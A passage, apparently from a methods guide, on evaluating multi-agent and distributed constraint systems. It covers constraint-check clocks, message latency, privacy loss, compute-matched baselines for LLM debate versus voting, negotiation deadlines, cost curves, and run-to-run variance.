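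Wall-clock time matters most to users, but it is hard to interpret in a simulation. If ten agents share one processor and each works for one second, the run takes ten seconds, although the same work could take one second on ten machines. A simulator can correct for this by giving each agent its own clock and attaching clock readings to messages.

### Non-concurrent constraint checks

NCCCs apply the same idea to computation. They are especially useful for DCOPs and for constraint satisfaction problems, in which agents only need to satisfy every constraint. Each agent keeps a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 whenever the agent checks a constraint. Every message carries the sender's counter. When a message arrives, the recipient updates its own counter:

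new counter = the larger of (own counter) and (sender's counter + t)

Here t is the time to deliver a message, measured in constraint checks. The final result is the highest counter among the agents.

Suppose agent A makes 100 checks and sends a message to agent B, which has made 60. B then makes 50 more checks. If delivery is instant, B's counter rises from 60 to 100 when the message arrives and ends at 150. If delivery takes as long as 50 checks, B's counter rises to 150 on arrival and ends at 200.

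The agents made 210 checks in total, but the result with instant delivery is only 150 because B made its first 60 while A was also working. If B had already made 120 checks when it processed the message, it would not have had to wait for A, so its counter would have stayed at 120 at that point and ended at 170.

Yeoh and colleagues tested the algorithms with fast communication (t = 0) and slow communication (t = 1,000). BnB-ADOPT was generally faster than NCBB on sparse graph-colouring problems but not on dense ones, where NCBB's additional communication links gave its agents information sooner. When communication was slow, the difference became negligible. A team that tested only with instant delivery might therefore choose an algorithm for a speed advantage that would mostly disappear if its own network were slow.

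In another of their comparisons, BnB-ADOPT was up to ten times faster than ADOPT on a variety of large problems, whether time was measured in NCCCs or cycles. ADOPT could still be faster on simple problems, where its estimates of future costs were more accurate.

NCCCs do not depend on the speed of a particular computer, but a "check" can mean different things. In graph colouring, it may mean only comparing two colours. *Multiagent Simple Temporal Problem* (2017) uses the term for an operation on three time intervals. Suppose event 2 happens 10 to 20 minutes after event 1, and event 3 happens 5 to 10 minutes after event 2. Event 3 must then happen 15 to 30 minutes after event 1. If an existing constraint allows 20 to 40 minutes, the agent narrows this to 20 to 30. The whole calculation counts as one check, so comparing this count with one from a colouring problem would make little sense.

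The update rule also works with other units. Suppose a manager sends a question to three language models at once. They answer after 4, 6 and 9 seconds, and the manager takes 3 seconds to combine the answers. The total computing time is 22 seconds, but the longest chain takes 12. Both numbers are worth reporting, because a user waits 12 seconds and may have to pay for 22.

### The dispute over APO

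In APO, an agent that cannot resolve a conflict by changing its own value can become a mediator for a group of agents. It collects information about their constraints, searches for a solution that suits the whole group, and tells the others which values to take. If the solution conflicts with an agent outside the group, the mediator adds that agent to the group. As the group grows, the mediator does more of the search.

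Mailler and Lesser compared APO with AWC by messages, cycles and *serial runtime*, which adds up the computing time of every agent. APO did better on all three measures in most of their tests. On one set of problems with 60 agents, APO's serial runtime averaged about 10 seconds and AWC's about nine hours.

Grinshpoun and Meisels (2014), in *Completeness and Performance of the APO Algorithm*, accepted the message count but objected to measuring cycles and serial runtime. They pointed out that a mediation session counts as one cycle even if it involves every agent. A mediator for ten agents might have to try up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 colourings, yet this search would count the same as a comparison of two colours. By this measure, any centralized algorithm solves every problem in one cycle. Serial runtime ignores the time agents save by working in parallel.

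They also found that APO could run forever if messages arrived in an unlucky order. They repaired the algorithm and tested the new version, CompAPO, on random problems with 15 agents and ten possible values for each. CompAPO sent far fewer messages than two other algorithms, ABT and AFC-CBJ, but needed up to a hundred times as many NCCCs. The original APO needed slightly more NCCCs than CompAPO, so the repair did not cause the high count.

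Besides changing the clock, Grinshpoun and Meisels used stronger rivals and a wider range of problems. AWC needed fewer NCCCs than CompAPO on sparse problems and somewhat fewer at medium density, but about ten times as many on dense ones. They stopped AWC's dense tests after 40 hours. Mailler and Lesser's choice of AWC as the only distributed rival therefore also helped make APO look good.

An algorithm that computes a lot but sends few messages may still be faster on a slow network. Suppose the longest chain of work takes 10,000 checks and 5 messages under one algorithm, and 1,000 checks and 50 messages under another. If delivering a message takes as long as t checks, the totals are 10,000 + 5t and 1,000 + 50t, so the first algorithm finishes sooner when t is greater than 200. Experimenters should rerun the update rule for each value of t, because a different chain may become the longest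 as messages get slower.

### Message latency

Slow messages do the most harm when agents have to wait for each other. In a *synchronous* algorithm, an agent waits for messages from all its neighbours before it takes the next step. If four messages arrive after 10 milliseconds and a fifth after 200, the agent waits 200 milliseconds. Its neighbours then have to wait for it, so one slow connection can hold up the whole system.

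*Latency-Aware 2-Opt Monotonic Local Search for Distributed Constraint Optimization* (Rachmut, Zivan and Yeoh, 2024) studies this problem in algorithms that let two agents change their values together. In MGM-2, each step takes five exchanges of messages. The agents use three to form pairs and choose their changes, and two to ensure that neighbours do not change at the same time. If every message takes 100 milliseconds, a step lasts at least half a second, even if computation is instant.

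Their alternative, LAMDLS-2, puts the agents in an order and uses it to determine who may pair with whom, so the agents need no additional messages to form pairs. Rachmut and colleagues found that LAMDLS-2 reached solutions of similar quality significantly faster than MGM-2 under several patterns of delay. They represent the network as a graph in which each connection has its own distribution of delays, so an experimenter can also test what happens when only some connections are slow.

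Message delays can change how a protocol behaves as well as how long it takes. Rachmut and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm, DALO, in which an agent accepts requests to join a group only until a timer runs out. If the timer is too short for the network, agents keep rejecting each other's requests. This fault would not appear in a simulator with instant delivery. Delays can also change the number of messages, because agents that act on outdated information may have to correct themselves. *Application of Asynchronous Weak Commitment Search in Autonomous Quality of Service Provision* (2014) notes that delays affect the message counts of some search algorithms more than others.

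Experimenters should therefore run each protocol with at least two realistic message delays and report the number of messages and the time taken at each delay. To simulate a delay correctly, the program that delivers the messages has to use the agents' simulated clocks, because pausing the whole simulation would stop agents that could have kept working.

### When the software cannot count the messages

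In *Dynamic Conflict Clustering with lightweight Learning and Strategic Repair*, Moghaddas and Caraffini (2026) tested a new algorithm, DCC-Incomplete, on 72 graph-colouring problems with 20 to 100 agents. DCC-Incomplete groups the agents that are currently in conflict, and a leader in each group coordinates their changes. The researchers ran three established algorithms, including DSA, through pyDCOP, a standard software library. They report a median of 6.5 messages per constraint for DCC-Incomplete and 303.7 for DSA.

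They warn that pyDCOP's internal handling of messages can prevent an exact count, so they rely on messages per constraint instead of totals. Dividing by the number of constraints helps compare small and large problems, but it cannot correct an inaccurate count. DSA sent about 48 times as many messages as DCC-Incomplete in total and 47 times as many per constraint.

The two algorithms also stopped under different conditions. DCC-Incomplete stops as soon as no agent is in conflict. DSA solved 77% of the sparse problems with 20 agents, yet its median run used all 150 of the cycles allowed, so many of its successful runs must have kept sending messages after finding a solution. If each agent sends its value to every neighbour in every cycle, 150 cycles produce 300 messages per constraint, which is almost exactly DSA's figure. That figure therefore depends mostly on the cycle limit and is a poor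 measure of how many messages DSA needed to find a solution.

DCC-Incomplete's count also seems to omit some communication. In one small test, three agents resolved their conflicts with four messages: a request, a proposal, an acceptance and a report of the new value. Agents on separate machines would need more messages to discover the conflicts and choose a leader. DCC-Incomplete may well send fewer messages than DSA, because it involves only agents that have conflicts, but the factor of 47 is not reliable.

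A comparison between two versions of DCC-Incomplete is more trustworthy because the same code counted the messages for both. When the algorithm got stuck, one version restarted at random, with a median of 12.5 messages per constraint. The other avoided assignments that had recently failed, and its median was 6.5. To compare different algorithms equally well, a team can put one counter at the point where every agent hands its messages to the network, and stop counting when the agents first reach a solution. If the agents need more messages to detect that they have finished, the team can report those separately.

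The same study shows that time limits and cycle limits can affect an algorithm differently. The installed version of pyDCOP could not stop GDBA, another established algorithm, after a set number of cycles, so Moghaddas and Caraffini gave it ten seconds. On sparse problems, GDBA completed about 174 cycles with 20 agents but only 28 with 100 agents, while DSA could use up to 150 cycles at both sizes.

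### Time to consensus when some sessions fail

Time to consensus is easy to average if every session ends in agreement. Suppose protocol X from the previous section always takes 20 rounds, while protocol Y takes 8 rounds in seven sessions and reaches no agreement in the other three.

| How Y's failed sessions count | Y's average | X's average |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 8 | 20 |
| As 40 rounds, the deadline | 17.6 | 20 |
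| As 60 rounds, if the deadline is 60 and the three sessions still fail | 23.6 | 20 |

With a 40-round deadline, Y's average is (7 × 8 + 3 × 40) ÷ 10 = 17.6. Y appears faster than X with any deadline below 48 rounds and slower with any deadline above that, even though its seven agreements always take 8 rounds. Leaving out the failures lowers Y's average to 8 rounds but hides the risk of never reaching a deal.

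Mailler and Lesser faced this problem with AWC, which they stopped after 1,000 cycles. On random problems with 60 agents and 2.3 constraints per agent, AWC finished only 55% of its runs and averaged 661 cycles, while APO finished every run and averaged 116. If AWC's unfinished runs counted as 1,000 cycles each, its finished runs averaged about 383. With a limit of 2,000, its overall average could have been as high as 1,111. APO clearly took fewer cycles, but these results don't show how many fewer.

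The best way to report time to consensus is a curve that shows the percentage of all sessions that have reached agreement by each round. Here are some points on the curves for X and Y:

| Protocol | By round 7 | By round 8 | By round 19 | By round 20 | By round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Y | 0% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The curve doesn't require a made-up time for failed sessions, and readers can apply their own deadlines to it. A user who needs an answer by round 10 should choose Y, because X never produces one that early. A user who can wait 20 rounds and must have a deal should choose X. Each curve should stop at the experiment's deadline. Because agents often concede more as a deadline approaches, a 40-round experiment cannot show what they would do with 60 rounds.

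If the report also needs a single number, the median is safer than the average. Y's median is 8 rounds and X's is 20, whatever the deadline. But the median alone doesn't show Y's failures, so the report has to give the agreement rate next to it. The median is also undefined if fewer than half the sessions reach agreement.

Failed sessions still use up time and money. With a 40-round deadline, Y spends 7 × 8 = 56 rounds on its seven agreements and 3 × 40 = 120 on its three failures, for a total of 176, or about 25 rounds per agreement. If the agents in the failed sessions had instead walked away after 5 rounds, Y would have used about 10 rounds per agreement. The report should therefore separate sessions in which an agent walked away from those that ran out of time. Walking away is a final decision, while agents that ran out of time might have agreed later.

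### Privacy loss

Agents may also have to reveal private information to reach an agreement. In *Asymmetric Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, Grinshpoun, Grubshtein and colleagues (2014) studied problems in which agents value the same joint decision differently, as when two people prefer different times for a meeting. The agents have to share some of these preferences to find a good solution for the group. Grinshpoun and colleagues therefore evaluated their local search algorithms by privacy as well as solution quality, and found the privacy loss to be minor.

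One way to measure privacy loss is to count the possibilities an observer can rule out. In the five-contract example, there are 120 ways to rank the contracts. If all are equally likely at first, a complete ranking contains log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits of information, each of which halves the number of possibilities.

Suppose both agents use the MiCRO strategy, each knows that the other does, and the buyer makes the first offer. The buyer offers A and then B, which reveals its first and second choices. When the buyer accepts C, the supplier can also work out that C is the buyer's third choice, which leaves only two possible rankings for the buyer. The table compares this with the single-text procedure that starts from E, in which the agents vote on a mediator's proposals.

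| Protocol | Whose ranking | Who learns about it | Rankings still possible | Bits revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating offers | Buyer's | Supplier | 2 | 5.9 |
| Alternating offers | Supplier's | Buyer | 6 | 4.3 |
| Voting | Buyer's | Mediator | 6 | 4.3 |
| Voting | Supplier's | Mediator | 4 | 4.9 |

In this example, yes-or-no votes reveal most of each agent's ranking. The main advantage of voting is that this information goes to a neutral mediator instead of an opponent, and that advantage is lost if the mediator announces the votes.

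In APO, a mediator learns the constraints of the agents in its group before it searches for a solution. Grinshpoun and Meisels recorded the size of the largest group in each run of their experiments. On the hardest problems of medium density, this group averaged about 12 of the 15 agents, so one agent typically learned the constraints of about four-fifths of the system. APO sends so few messages partly because a mediator that already knows the agents' constraints can search without asking them anything more.

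An average over all 15 agents would hide how much a single mediator learned. A privacy report should therefore give the average, the most that any one agent learned, and which agent that was.

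## Giving each system the same resources

A system that makes more model calls can win just by making more attempts, as in the earlier example of ten agents that never exchange a message. Even when no program can check the answers, the system can take a majority vote. If a language model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote over five independent answers is right about 68% of the time, and a vote over 21 answers is right about 83% of the time. A team of five agents that reaches 75% by debating has beaten a single agent, but a larger vote using the same computation might have done better.

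Similarly, a negotiation protocol that gets through more proposals can find better deals without making better use of what the agents tell each other.

### A rule for unequal budgets

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a method for separating these effects, Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation, which appeared in November 2026. Experimenters who use it record six resources for each system:

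- thinking tokens, which a model uses for private reasoning
- total tokens, both read and written
- money
- time
- independent samples, meaning separate attempts at the problem
- calls to outside tools, such as a program that checks answers

Two systems rarely use equal amounts of all six resources, so the experimenters decide which ones matter for their claim before they see any results. They then count a gain over a baseline only if the baseline used at least as much of those resources. If a baseline used no more of them and did at least as well, they reject the claimed gain.

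Suppose a debate answers 72% of questions correctly with 10,000 tokens per question. The table shows what a comparison with a vote would establish.

| | Vote scores 70% | Vote scores 73% |
|---|---|---|
| Vote uses 8,000 tokens | Undecided, because the debate had more tokens | The debate has no gain |
| Vote uses 12,000 tokens | The debate's gain counts | Undecided, because the vote had more tokens |

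Under this rule, experimenters do not have to match budgets exactly. If the debate loses to a vote that used fewer resources, the result is conclusive for the chosen resources. Beating a vote that used more shows only that the debate beat that baseline, since another method without communication might still match it.

### How many samples a debate is worth

To choose a baseline that uses enough tokens, an experimenter can work out how many independent samples cost as much as one debate. Let K be the number of agents, T the number of rounds, and r the completion share, which is the fraction of a sample's tokens that the model writes instead of reads. Each agent answers once per round, which costs as much as KT samples. From the second round on, each agent also reads the latest message from each of the K − 1 others, and reading a message costs r of a sample. The total is

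k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

With five agents, two rounds and a completion share of 0.5, this gives

k = 5 × 2 + 1 × 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 20

A vote over five samples, one for each agent, would therefore use only a quarter of the debate's tokens. With a third round, the debate would use as many tokens as 35 samples, or 52.5 if the agents also reread all the messages from earlier rounds, including their own.

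Longer prompts reduce the number of samples that use as many tokens as a debate, because messages then make up a smaller share of the debate's tokens. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's examples, three agents debate for two rounds with a 400-token prompt and 100-token answers. The first round uses 3 × 500 = 1,500 tokens. In the second, each agent also reads two 100-token messages, so the round uses 3 × 700 = 2,100 tokens. The total of 3,600 tokens equals 7.2 samples of 500 tokens each.

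Two systems can use the same number of tokens but cost different amounts of money. Suppose writing a token costs five times as much as reading one. The debate that uses as many tokens as 20 samples consists of 10 samples plus 20 readings of a message. Half of each sample's tokens are written, so reading a message costs a sixth as much as a whole sample. The debate therefore costs as much as 10 + 20/6, or about 13, samples. The difference can be large because debates involve so much reading. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as letting an agent correct its own work alone. In one of their tests, Llama 3.1 8B read 15,342 tokens per problem during debate and wrote 2,467.

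The formula also assumes that all answers are about the same length. Once the debate has run, using its logged token count is a better way to decide how many answers the vote should include.

### What happened to debate's apparent gains

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the rule to results from *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025). Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, average accuracy was 0.670 for a single run and 0.715 for a debate among five agents, an apparent gain of 0.045. But a majority vote over five samples reached 0.747, so the debate scored 0.031 lower than the vote (calculated before rounding). The vote used the debaters' first-round answers, written before they had read each other's messages, so it used no more of any resource than the debate did. Under the rule, the debate therefore cannot be credited with a gain.

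He also examined nine published studies, including this one. Five compared the same multi-agent systems with both a single run and a baseline that combined several samples. The multi-agent system beat the single run in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it did no better than the multi-sample baseline. Only 15 of those 53 wins over the single run were clearly distinguishable from chance, so many of them may have been noise. Some of the other 70 wins are also uncertain, because the studies often gave the multi-sample baseline less computation or did not report how much it used.

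Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits of multi-agent systems, so these counts do not show how often such gains disappear across the field. In a study by Wunderlich and colleagues, debate still had a small advantage at roughly comparable computation, scoring 70.0% on 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, compared with 68.7% for a vote over ten samples. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found a slight average advantage for debate, though many wins and losses cancelled out.

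In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 23 small models and found no such advantage. Three agents debating for three rounds beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on the three tests with room to improve. Compared with a vote over nine samples, the debate did no better on two of those tests and 2.3 points worse on the third. The vote and the debate each used nine model calls, but the debate's calls included more input text. With a completion share of 0.5, the debate would use as many tokens as 15 samples, so the vote did as well or better with fewer tokens.

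Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment shows how debate can waste computation. On 250 multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.8% in a single run and 56.7% with five-agent debate. A vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% with 29% fewer tokens than the debate. Debating agents can persuade each other of the same mistake, which a vote cannot correct. By the end of the debate, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

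### Equal budgets for thinking

Another approach is to fix the budget in advance and let each system divide it. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, April 2026) did this with thinking tokens, testing four models on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. A single agent received the whole budget, while five multi-agent designs each split the same budget among their agents. The table shows average accuracy for the single agent and three of the designs. In the sequential design, agents work through steps in order. In the ensemble, they answer separately and a judge picks one answer.

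| Thinking-token budget | Single agent | Sequential | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single agent had the highest average score at every budget except 100 tokens, which Tran and Kiela found was too small for any of the systems to reason usefully. Its lead over debate was small at the largest budgets, and it did not lead in every case. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 47.0% with debate and 41.9% alone on the harder questions with 5,000 tokens. Prompting the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%.

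The budgets were upper limits, and the models often used much less. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on the harder questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced about 260 tokens of visible reasoning per question as a single agent and about 530 in the sequential design. The single agent still scored higher, 33.1% to 28.7%, so unequal use of the budget cannot explain its lead. If the sequential design had scored higher, it would have been unclear whether the design or the extra tokens were responsible.

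*Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) studied a stricter limit in which reading and thinking share one window of tokens. Suppose the window is 3,000 tokens, the question and instructions take 200, and each message takes 400. An agent working alone has 2,800 tokens left for thinking. An agent in a group of five reads four messages and has 1,200 left, and one in a group of eight reads seven and has none left.

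Voting without communication did at least as well as debate in 93% of 980 combinations of model, task, window and group size. Voting was significantly better in 57%, debate was significantly better in 0.5%, and the rest showed no significant difference. Voting led by 42 percentage points with a window of 1,200 tokens, but by less than one point with 6,000. Nguyen and colleagues used open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. A system with a much larger window would still use tokens to read messages, but it might not have to cut any reasoning to make room for them.

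### When one agent cannot replace several

In most of these tests, every agent saw the same question and wanted the same answer, so a single agent or a vote could replace the team. Even then, damaged information can weaken the case for a single agent. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words in the context with random ones, the sequential design did better than the single agent.

A vote is an even worse substitute when each agent has only part of the information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with 200 problems in which five agents had to choose the best of four candidates using ten criteria. Every agent saw the four criteria that favoured a decoy. The other six favoured the right candidate strongly enough to outweigh those four, but each agent saw only two of the six. An agent that judged its own evidence correctly would therefore choose the decoy.

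| Method | Correct answers | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Debate with split evidence | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Vote over 30 answers from split evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate with messages from other problems | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Random choice | 25.0% | none |

Voting lowered accuracy because it reinforced the agents' shared error. A single answer from split evidence was right about 14% of the time, a vote over five answers about 8%, and a vote over 30 answers 1%. Debate beat the 30-answer vote by 17 percentage points. That vote used 2.5% fewer tokens than debate, so the result is undecided under the strict rule, but more votes would hardly have helped.

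But the debate's advantage doesn't show that the agents combined their evidence. They mentioned all their private clues in only 6% of the problems, and they did at least as well when the experimenter replaced their messages with text from unrelated problems, although this control used 48% more tokens. The unrelated messages may have helped by getting agents to abandon the decoy. When an agent and its four peers had all chosen the decoy, the agent changed its answer only 4% of the time in the real debate and 63% of the time with unrelated messages. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and stronger models may share evidence better.

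If the agents could pool their evidence, a single agent with all of it would be the obvious choice here, because it is more accurate and about 30 times cheaper. If privacy or cost prevents pooling, the single agent's score is only an upper reference point, and a fair baseline has to work from the same partial views as the agents.

When agents have different owners, experimenters should compare a negotiation protocol with methods the owners could actually adopt, such as another protocol that keeps the same information private. A fully informed mediator isn't a real alternative to alternating offers, even if it uses the same number of tokens, unless the buyer and the supplier would both give it their preferences and trust it to choose.

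Each owner should also have a separate budget. A protocol that uses 2,000 of the buyer's tokens and 18,000 of the supplier's has the same total as one that uses 10,000 of each, but it puts a much larger burden on the supplier. The side with more computation may also get a better share of the deal, and an experimenter could mistake that advantage for an effect of the rules.

### Deadlines in seconds or in rounds

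A deadline also limits each agent's resources, and whether it is set in time or rounds can decide who wins. ANAC's agents originally had three minutes, while *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used a limit of 40 rounds. In three minutes, a simple program can make thousands of offers, but a language model can make only a few dozen. With 40 rounds, both can make 40 offers, but a model that takes 5 seconds per offer uses 200 seconds of computation, while a program that takes 0.01 seconds per offer uses 0.4 seconds.

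Deadlines in seconds therefore favour agents with fast code, while agents that compute heavily do better when the deadline is in rounds. Designers also adapt their agents to the limit they expect. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026) describes a competition in which an agent negotiated with several opponents in turn and had to consider how each deal would affect the later ones. To save time, some entrants searched future deals only to a certain depth. With a limit only on rounds, they could have searched further without running out of time.

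Language models may also respond differently to turn limits and time limits. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest negotiate a hiring package. The copies reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations with a limit of five to nine turns, but in only 4% with a limit of 240 to 360 seconds.

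A shortage of turns does not fully explain why the agents rarely reached a deal under the time limit. Each message used up time at a speaking rate of 150 words per minute, so an average message of 93 words took about 37 seconds. The agents still exchanged 6.7 messages on average, and with a limit of five turns they had almost always agreed. When they could see how many seconds remained, the deal rate rose from 4% to 32%. Sehgal and colleagues treat the contrast between turn limits and time limits as diagnostic, not as a matched comparison, because a turn limit also removes the penalty for long messages.

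Reasoning can use up the time as well. Qwen3-8B reached a deal in 31% of its timed negotiations with reasoning off and in none with it on. It generated about 2,500 reasoning tokens per message, which left time for very few offers. Someone who tested one protocol with reasoning and another without it could easily mistake the effect of reasoning for a difference between the protocols.

The experiment should use the kind of deadline that the system's users will face. A marketplace that closes at noon should be tested with a time limit, on hardware like the marketplace's. A researcher who wants to know how well a protocol uses each exchange can limit messages instead, but should also cap tokens or processor time so that agents can't compute without limit. Messages are a safer unit than rounds because a round of AMOP contains many more of them than a round of SAOP.

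If a negotiation is timed, each agent should have its own clock, as in chess, unless real users would share one. With a shared clock, a slow agent also uses up its opponent's time. Every protocol should give its agents the same information about how much time or how many messages remain. If the team cannot tell whether its users will face a time limit or a message limit, it should test both and report any change in the protocols' ranking.

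### Quality against cost

Comparing two systems at a single token budget can mislead even when both get the same number of tokens. In Tran and Kiela's results, debate beats the single agent at 100 tokens and loses at 1,000. Averaging over all six budgets doesn't fix this, because debate then scores slightly higher, 39.7% to 39.5%, even though it led at only one budget.

Experimenters should therefore test each protocol at several budgets and plot quality against cost. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argued for this using results from 164 programming problems. One simple baseline ran a model up to five times, with more randomness each time, until its program passed the example tests. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the best complex agent's. One of the complex agents cost over 50 times as much as the baseline, which a ranking by accuracy alone would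 not have shown.

The invented numbers below show how such a curve might look for two negotiation protocols. Each number is the sum of utilities, averaged over all sessions, including those without a deal.

| Tokens per session | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating offers | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| Mediated negotiation | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1.20 | 1.26 |

The curves cross between 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, so users with small budgets should choose alternating offers and those with large budgets should choose mediation. A team that tested only at 10,000 tokens, or only at 40,000, would have recommended one protocol to both groups.

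Kapoor and colleagues point out that users can also mix two systems. In this example, a user who runs alternating offers with 10,000 tokens for half the sessions and mediation with 20,000 for the rest would use an average of 15,000 tokens per session and get an average score of 1.15. A third protocol that scored only 1.12 with 15,000 tokens would not be worth adopting on these measures, even if neither of the other two alone used fewer tokens and scored higher.

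Four or five budgets, each about twice the last, are usually enough to show whether one protocol overtakes another as the budget grows. The smallest should still leave the agents room to finish a negotiation, and the largest should be near the point where more computation stops helping. Agents need to know their budget and may need separate tuning for each one, since an agent with a concession schedule suited to 40,000 tokens could run out of tokens at 5,000 before finishing the negotiation. The horizontal axis should show the computation that sessions actually used, which can be far below the limit.

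Tokens and seconds need separate plots, because independent samples can run at the same time, while the second round of a debate has to wait for the first. For a purchasing decision, the cost should be calculated at current prices. Publishing the token counts as well lets others recalculate the cost when prices change.

The report should also include the cost of designing the system, but separately from the running cost, because a company pays it only once. In another experiment, Kapoor and colleagues spent extra computation on finding cheaper prompts. With GPT-3.5, this cut the running cost by 53% at similar accuracy, and the savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 tasks. A company that negotiates 50 contracts a year might reasonably skip such a search, while a marketplace that handles thousands a day would recover the cost within hours.

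## Repeating runs and testing differences

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, ran the same 100 tasks on two set-ups that should have behaved alike. One solved 18 more tasks than the other, but when they repeated the experiment, the same set-up solved 3 fewer than the other.

The experiment was meant to compare two ways of warning agents about earlier failures. The tasks came from τ²-bench, a test in which an agent helps customers of an online shop and a program checks the shop's database afterwards. Claude Haiku 4.5 played both the agent and the customer, and the agent had two attempts at each task. After a failed first attempt, the software stored the agent's last three tool calls. In the *pull* set-up, the agent's instructions for the second attempt included a summary of those calls. In the *intercept* set-up, the software attached a warning whenever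 the agent repeated one of them. A third set-up had no coordination.

The store was empty during the first attempt, so all three set-ups should have done equally well. This table shows the gaps between them on first attempts, in percentage points.

| Comparison | First run | Second run | Both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull minus intercept | +18 | −3 | +7.5 |
| Pull minus no coordination | +8 | −3 | +2.5 |
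| No coordination minus intercept | +10 | 0 | +5 |

The researchers used a *paired* comparison, matching results task by task. In the first run, pull solved 27 tasks that intercept failed, intercept solved 9 that pull failed, and the other 64 came out the same. The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least this large if the set-ups are equal. Here it was 0.012 after a correction for making three comparisons, which is below the 0.05 threshold researchers usually use for statistical significance.

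Pull's code still ran during first attempts but returned the instructions unchanged. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy therefore initially suspected that it had a hidden effect, but withdrew that explanation after the second run. The cleanest comparison is between intercept and no coordination, because neither set-up did anything extra. Over both runs, the 95% interval for their difference (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) was −2 to +12 points. For pull and intercept, it was −1 to +15 points.

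### Why equivalent set-ups get different results

The software sent identical first requests in every case the researchers checked. But the company that hosts the model offers no way to fix the model's random choices, and answers can vary even at temperature 0, the setting that should always select the most likely word. Once the simulated customer phrased something differently, the rest of the conversation could change too.

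*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traced this process in 60,000 attempts at programming tasks. Two attempts at one task, both run at temperature 0, were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

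Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. They calculate that it typically takes about nine full runs of each agent to detect a true improvement of 2 points, and 36 to detect an improvement of 1 point.

Another reason not to set the temperature to 0 is that doing so can increase the variation between questions (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). A model that answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may score 1 and 0 at temperature 0. Experimenters should use the temperature that users will use and average over repeated runs.

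Most of the gaps in the shop experiment are about as large as chance alone would produce. In each comparison, roughly 30 of the 100 tasks came out differently. If each of those 30 was equally likely to favor either side, the gap has a *standard error* (its typical distance from the true value) of √30, or about 5.5 points, so gaps of up to 11 points in either direction would be unsurprising. The 18-point gap is harder to explain by chance, but the second run showed no evidence of a lasting difference.

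### Published gains below this range

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compare their results with gains reported for recent coordination systems. They state that seven of the ten gains are below 12 points, the upper end of the cleanest interval, and that one more is between 12 and 15. The ten results in their table come from only eight papers, because two papers appear twice. One of the seven is the six-point advantage of individual messages over broadcasts for GPT-OSS in SILO-BENCH.

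These gains may still be real. The range applies to one model on one set of tasks, and the researchers present the table to show why such ranges should be measured, not to judge the other papers. The gaps were about 0 on airline tasks and ranged from about 3 to 20 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the shop tasks. Each of these checks used only 30 tasks, so they provide little evidence of how much the range varies.

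The range also depends on the number of tasks. With 2,000 tasks instead of 100, the standard error would fall from 5.5 points to about 1.2, and a six-point gain would be convincing. Readers of a coordination paper should therefore look for an interval calculated from its own repeated runs, and be wary of a small gain reported without one.

### What counts as one independent result

An experimenter can run thousands of sessions and learn little more than a few dozen would show. Sessions that share something important tend to have similar outcomes, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated sessions.

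| What the sessions share | Example | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| A scenario | 20 repeats of one contract negotiation | Scenarios |
| A conversation history | Eight agents talking in one group | Groups |
| A training run | Thousands of games by one trained team | Training runs |
| A person | Two negotiations with each participant | People |
| A model or opponent | Every agent negotiates with MiCRO | Models or opponents, if the claim covers others |

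Suppose a team runs two protocols 20 times on each of 64 scenarios. Protocol P's true advantage over Q varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the randomness of a single run adds another 0.05. With K repeats of each scenario, the standard error of the average difference is

√((0.04² + 0.05²/K) ÷ 64)

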